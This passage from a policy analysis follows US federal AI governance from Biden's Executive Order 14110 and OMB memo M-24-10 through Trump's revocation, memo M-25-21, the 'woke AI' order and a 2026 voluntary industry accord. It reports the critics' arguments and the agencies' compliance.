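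Villasenor objected on legal grounds that the order used the Defense Production Act to regulate companies, when Congress had passed it to help the country produce what it needed for national security. He also warned that a government database of who holds the most valuable models, how they protect them and where the big clusters are would be "a target list" for foreign spies and hackers, and he had little faith in the government's ability to keep it secret. Large data centers are hard to hide, so their locations might have told a foreign government little, but a description of each company's defenses would have been much more useful.

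Friedler and colleagues, by contrast, thought the section covered too little, though they liked testing models in advance and reporting the results. Because it rested on a defense statute, it dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure and left out most of what worried the public about generative AI. They wrote that the thresholds had "little substantive justification" and that the definitions seemed to come straight from a policy paper by OpenAI and others. Models below the thresholds could turn out to be dangerous as the technology changed. They also objected to making red-teaming the only safeguard, when the draft rules for the government's own AI required several.

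The order partly addressed the concern about thresholds by telling Commerce to update them regularly. The complaint about scope is harder to fix because it conflicts with Villasenor's. If it was already a stretch to use a defense statute to require reports on weapons risks, a president could hardly have used it to require reports on biased hiring software, so a broader reporting duty needed a new law.

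Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, quoted Villasenor's phrase when she opened the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The transcript is dated March 21, 2024, a day after the date Brookings gives. Republicans invited three critics of the order, all from policy groups: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute.

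Chilson, who made the most careful legal case, argued that the Defense Production Act deals with threats to the country's ability to supply its defense needs, and that the United States already led the world in AI. He said the reports would create sensitive documents but would not increase production of anything else. He also argued that a president could not use the law to act before Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. Attorneys general from 20 states had made a similar argument in a letter to the Commerce Department. The critics also expected companies to keep models below the threshold or move abroad to avoid reporting.

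Some of the criticism went beyond the order's text. Huddleston warned that innovators would have to seek permission and submit to tests run by the government. Section 4.2 required reports, including test results, but it did not require a license to train a model or have the government run the tests. Thierer feared that "open-ended language" on algorithmic discrimination would lead to a new regulatory regime, but the order tied that language to existing law. He wanted to regulate AI sector by sector through existing powers, much as MacCarthy and Engler did.

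Turner Lee called the order "preparation", not overreach, and argued that the White House had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had failed to legislate. Representative Gerald Connolly, a Democrat, supported her, saying that the sitting Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. This is a good explanation of why Biden acted, but it doesn't answer Chilson, because a statute does not grant more power when Congress is slow. On security, Mace pointed out that hackers had got into the commerce secretary's own email and asked whether the department could protect the companies' secrets. Turner Lee said yes but did not elaborate.

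Her better point was that the dispute concerned a small part of the order. She told the subcommittee that protecting against bias needed transparency and disclosure and "does not require the use of the DPA". A court could have struck down the reporting duty and left every civil rights assignment in place. The House Oversight Committee majority ignored this distinction in the *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024), which called the whole order "a clear example of executive overreach".

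### What agencies had done after a year

In 2023 Kerry called the order a "full mobilization of the federal government" and predicted that it would strain agencies with little AI expertise. But Radsch cited the administration's own report card, which listed all 150 of the order's requirements as complete. Counts of the requirements varied, with Chilson finding 136 deliverables and Connolly citing more than 100 actions.

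The total is less impressive than it sounds, because the administration assessed its own compliance and many of the requirements were to write something. An agency that published guidance on time met its requirement even if no employer or landlord changed anything. The total is decent evidence that agencies followed instructions, which they had often failed to do with the two Trump-era reporting duties, but poor evidence about discrimination.

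The anniversary article's introduction also wrongly lists Version 1.0 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework among the order's achievements. The framework came out in January 2023, nine months before the order, as Turner Lee had told Congress. The mistake may have arisen because the order asked for a companion guide on generative AI.

Klein changed his mind the most. In 2023 he complained that the order largely ignored financial regulators and asked the Treasury Department for only one report, on AI and cybersecurity. He was particularly worried that regulators would hold new AI lending models to strict standards while exempting the dominant FICO score. Lenders would then keep rejecting creditworthy people, he argued, disproportionately people of color. A year later he called Treasury's response "the gold standard". The department had written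 the report, brought the financial regulators together for a two-day symposium, and asked the public for information about AI in finance.

He praised the effort but admitted that it remained to be seen what the regulators would do. He didn't return to the FICO question, which mattered most for borrowers. Brookings had co-hosted the symposium, so he was partly praising his own institution's event. Still, Treasury did more than the order asked, which supports Engler's view that agencies do their best work on problems they choose themselves.

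In 2023 Radsch objected that the order failed to confront the largest technology companies' hold on data, chips and cloud computing. That was a little unfair, since the order names dominant firms' control of these resources as a risk, but it offered weak remedies, mainly telling agencies to use their existing powers to promote competition. A year later she credited the order with real progress on safety but still thought it did little about monopoly power. She worried that the government would make the problem worse by buying AI from the same few firms without laws to protect competition. She wanted Congress to regulate cloud providers as public utilities, and the government to use its purchasing power to demand responsible AI.

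## The 2025 revocation and the rules for government AI use

Executive Order 14110 set its strictest rules for the government's own use of AI, and OMB detailed them in the Biden AI memo (M-24-10). In the Brookings anniversary collection, Kerry called the memo perhaps the most consequential product of the order. The memo's history also shows most clearly what Trump's revocation changed.

### How the Biden AI memo worked

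The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft memo on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. OMB received about 200 written comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB's director, Young, issued the final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on March 28, 2024. It set rules for nearly all federal agencies, including the independent regulators that the order had left out. The memo did not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow its minimum practices.

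For everyone else, the process had four steps:

1. Classify each use of AI. OMB listed uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting, such as screening job applicants or monitoring public housing tenants, and others that it presumed to affect safety. For any other use, the agency had to ask whether the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affected rights or safety.
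2. Put the minimum practices in place. The agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and data, test the system in realistic conditions, and have people who had not helped develop it review the results. For rights-impacting AI, it also had to look for demographic disparities and reduce them.
3. Keep monitoring the system once it was in use.
4. Stop using any covered AI that did not meet these requirements by December 1, 2024.

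An agency could treat a system on OMB's list as harmless only after its chief AI officer had assessed that system's risks in writing. The officer then had to report the decision to OMB. Every agency had to name a senior official to this post within 60 days.

The chief AI officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Agencies had to publish summaries of these waivers. They could also ask OMB for one extension of up to a year, but only before October 15, 2024. The weakness was that the officer who granted waivers was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

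### "Hard accountability" and the Justice Department's four uses

Friedler and colleagues read the draft in November 2023 and wrote that it and the order "mandate hard accountability", unlike voluntary standards and company commitments. They especially valued the duty to stop using a system that lacked safeguards. They also liked OMB's list, because agencies could start protecting people without assessing every system from scratch. They thought vendors might start to build and test their products differently, since the rules covered AI that agencies bought.

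They were less sure who would do all this work. An agency might treat its chief AI officer as a purely technical appointment and neglect the effects on the public. OMB had not yet decided what agencies would have to report, and journalists and researchers had already found known AI systems missing from the inventories.

Friedler returned to that last problem about a month before the December 2024 deadline. She noted that the Justice Department had listed only four uses of AI in its 2023 inventory, none of them facial recognition, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found that the department used it extensively. The example is strong because outsiders can hardly check the safeguards on a system they have never heard of. She also noted that agencies could interpret the new rules narrowly.

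Reporting later improved. *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) counts over 1,700 uses in the 2024 inventory, 227 of them high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 351 flagged uses for the same year, and its percentages imply a total of about 2,130, so it probably used a fuller version of the data. The 2026 paper's figures also imply that the Justice Department listed about 315 uses for 2025, up from four for 2023. Some of that growth must be new software, but such a large increase in two years mainly suggests that the 2023 list was badly incomplete.

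### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked the order seven weeks after the compliance deadline, ending the reporting duty for AI developers and the order's remaining instructions to agencies. But the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains. The Biden AI memo therefore stayed in place for another ten weeks.

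The memo also had some legal support apart from the order, since Young had cited two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. The first requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, and a president cannot revoke that requirement. The minimum practices were more vulnerable because they came only from the order and OMB.

Before the revocation, the introduction to the Brookings anniversary collection suggested that the order's tenets "may outlive any possible repeal" because so much of the work was happening inside agencies. That proved right for the government's own AI but not for the duties on companies. In the same collection, Turner Lee noted that Trump had already said he planned to revoke the order, and she wanted Congress to write the order's risk frameworks into law first.

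Trump had called Biden's plan "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI innovation and imposes radical left-wing ideas", according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025). Thierer of R Street had made a milder version of the innovation argument at the 2024 House hearing. Neither objection fits the OMB memo very well, since the memo regulated agencies and affected companies only as suppliers.

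### Five points kept and two lost

Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) reports that, three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order directing OMB to revise the memo. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21 (the Trump AI memo), on April 3, 2025. The White House (2025) said the new memo would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

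After that announcement, the amount that OMB kept is surprising. Friedler and Selbst found five points of agreement between the two memos:

- Both single out high-impact systems and list uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact.
- Both rely on chief AI officers and a council that coordinates them.
- Both forbid an agency to use a covered system until safeguards are in place.
- Both require largely the same safeguards, including testing, impact assessments, independent review, human oversight and a way to appeal.
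- Both require a public inventory.

The Trump memo combined rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI". It gave agencies 365 days to document their safeguards, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An agency that had missed the December 2024 deadline therefore had until April 2026. Small, short pilot projects could be exempt if the chief AI officer certified them, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* (2025). OMB also dropped some uses from its list, including those involving election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent.

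The May 2025 Brookings article concluded that OMB had reinforced the Biden-era structure instead of dismantling it. That is broadly correct, but the article did not discuss the two losses that Friedler and Selbst identified in August. It also presented public disclosure of waivers as new, although the Biden memo had already required agencies to publish summaries.

One loss was the broader equity requirement. The Biden memo told agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable, whereas the Trump memo covers only unlawful discrimination. Trump's separate order against disparate impact, issued the same month, discouraged agencies from treating unequal results as unlawful.

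OMB also removed the Biden memo's requirement to notify people that they were subject to a high-impact system. Friedler and Selbst saw this as a move away from individual rights and toward managing risks in general. They worried about people who lose government services after an AI system flags them for fraud.

### A benefits cut under each memo

Suppose a federal agency uses AI to look for fraud among people who receive disability benefits. The program confuses a woman with someone of the same name who has a full-time job and flags her, so an employee stops her payments. The program also wrongly flags 4% of Black recipients and 2% of white recipients, though nobody intended the difference.

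Under the Biden memo, the agency should have tested the program beforehand and might have caught the problem with names. It would have had to act on the gap between 4% and 2% even if no court would call it unlawful. The agency also had to tell the woman about the AI, so she would have known to ask what record it had matched to hers, and to let her appeal to a person.

Under the Trump memo, the agency still has to test the program and offer human review. Other laws would normally require it to send her a letter about losing her benefits, but under the memo the letter does not have to mention the AI. She might spend months collecting medical records to prove she is disabled, when the actual problem is somebody else's wages. The agency has to correct the racial disparity only if it counts as unlawful discrimination, which is hard to establish without disparate impact because nobody meant to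 discriminate.

Her position was not especially strong under the Biden memo either. The memo stated that it did "not create rights or obligations for the public", so she could not have used it to sue an agency that skipped the testing. If a state had run the program with its own software, the minimum practices might not have applied, because OMB did not require agencies to make them a condition of federal grants. Under either memo, the agency could argue that the flag was not a principal basis for the decision, since an employee had looked at the case.

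### The AI Action Plan and "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump released his AI Action Plan along with several executive orders. The plan credits the new OMB memo with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". One of the orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", added a different kind of rule for government AI. When agencies buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots, they may contract only with developers who keep the models free of "top-down ideological bias". Trump argued that Biden's focus on equity had pushed an ideology into AI and harmed its development. He promised that the government would use only AI that "pursues truth, fairness, and strict impartiality".

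Wheeler responded on July 31 in Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. He argued that nobody had defined "ideological bias", so developers would have to guess what the administration wanted. As a warning, he cited Missouri's attorney general, who had written to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He added that large companies had the resources to handle such demands, but small ones might not. He also called the policy censorship and a violation of the First Amendment.

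The vagueness objection is the most convincing. The constitutional objection is less certain because the government is acting as a customer, and customers can usually specify what they want to buy. Wheeler also asked whether developers who correct discriminatory systems would lose federal contracts for being too "woke". The order's focus on language models limits this risk, since many programs that score applicants or detect fraud use other technology. Still, a company selling a language model for hiring would be in a difficult position, because the Trump memo requires agencies to prevent unlawful discrimination while the order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of bias.

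Kerry was more interested in the plan's foreign policy. He wrote in the Brookings collection that the plan's order on exporting complete packages of American AI technology "adds fuel to the sovereign AI fire", a reference to other countries' efforts to keep control of the AI they use.

### Whether agencies complied

By 2025, agencies were listing far more of their AI. The April 2026 Brookings report found over 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, of which 445 were high-impact. But over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, so the public could not check most of the systems with the greatest effect on people. The safeguards themselves may still have existed, and the inventory covered a period before the April 2026 deadline. The inventory also left out any AI introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting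 initiative.

Friedler's concern about narrow interpretations also proved justified, though on a modest scale. Of the uses Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 175 kept their high-impact status and 32 lost it. Nine of those 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that helps sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32, agencies explained that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

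The Trump memo's definition of high-impact AI refers to "a principal basis", as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* quotes it, so a decision could have several. If an agency reads this as "the" principal basis, it can exclude almost any tool whose output an employee considers along with other evidence. Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security disagreed about this. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classified such tools as not high-impact, while Customs and Border Protection classified them as high-impact.

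Agencies also lost people who could have done the work. Biden's order had started a hiring drive, and about a quarter of the government's AI job listings since 2016 date from 2024 or later. According to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, many of the new employees were still on probation when mass layoffs began in February 2025, which made them easy to dismiss. OMB kept human oversight as one of its safeguards, but Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department technology official said in October 2026 that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable."

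The role of chief AI officer remained under Trump, with somewhat different priorities. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, call Biden's approach "governance-led adoption" and Trump's "adoption-led governance". They found that Trump's council of chief AI officers leaned toward cybersecurity and operations, while Biden's had a wider mix of policy, science, health and legal backgrounds. This resembles the technical shift that Friedler, Haven and Chen had worried about in 2023. But the evidence is thin, because the 2026 study compared only 17 Biden-era members with nine under Trump, and classified the first group by their previous jobs and the second by their current ones.

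At least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer by July 2024. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 who had left and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. This finding gives little indication of how well the officers had enforced the rules.

### Voluntary oversight of AI companies

After Biden's reporting requirement ended, the administration returned to overseeing AI companies in June 2026 with an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (title as given in BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*). According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, the process began after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The government reportedly finished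 a voluntary framework for the most capable models in August but did not publish it. In June, it had already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public access.

CTI scholars wanted legal duties that applied to every developer. When AI companies offered the G7 governments a shared system of standards, Wheeler advised accepting it on the condition that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards be enforceable (*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, Brookings, 2026). David Beier, of the investment firm Bay City Capital, and CTI's MacCarthy argued in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026) that only swift legislation could restore Americans' trust in AI.

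On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that laws might follow.

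Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the pact lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a serious flaw even if the auditors are honest, because a company that writes weak controls can pass an audit of them and still release a dangerous model. The Biden AI memo had at least given agencies an external list of safeguards and a date after which they had to stop using systems without them.

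The administration may still go further. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is around the beginning of February 2027.
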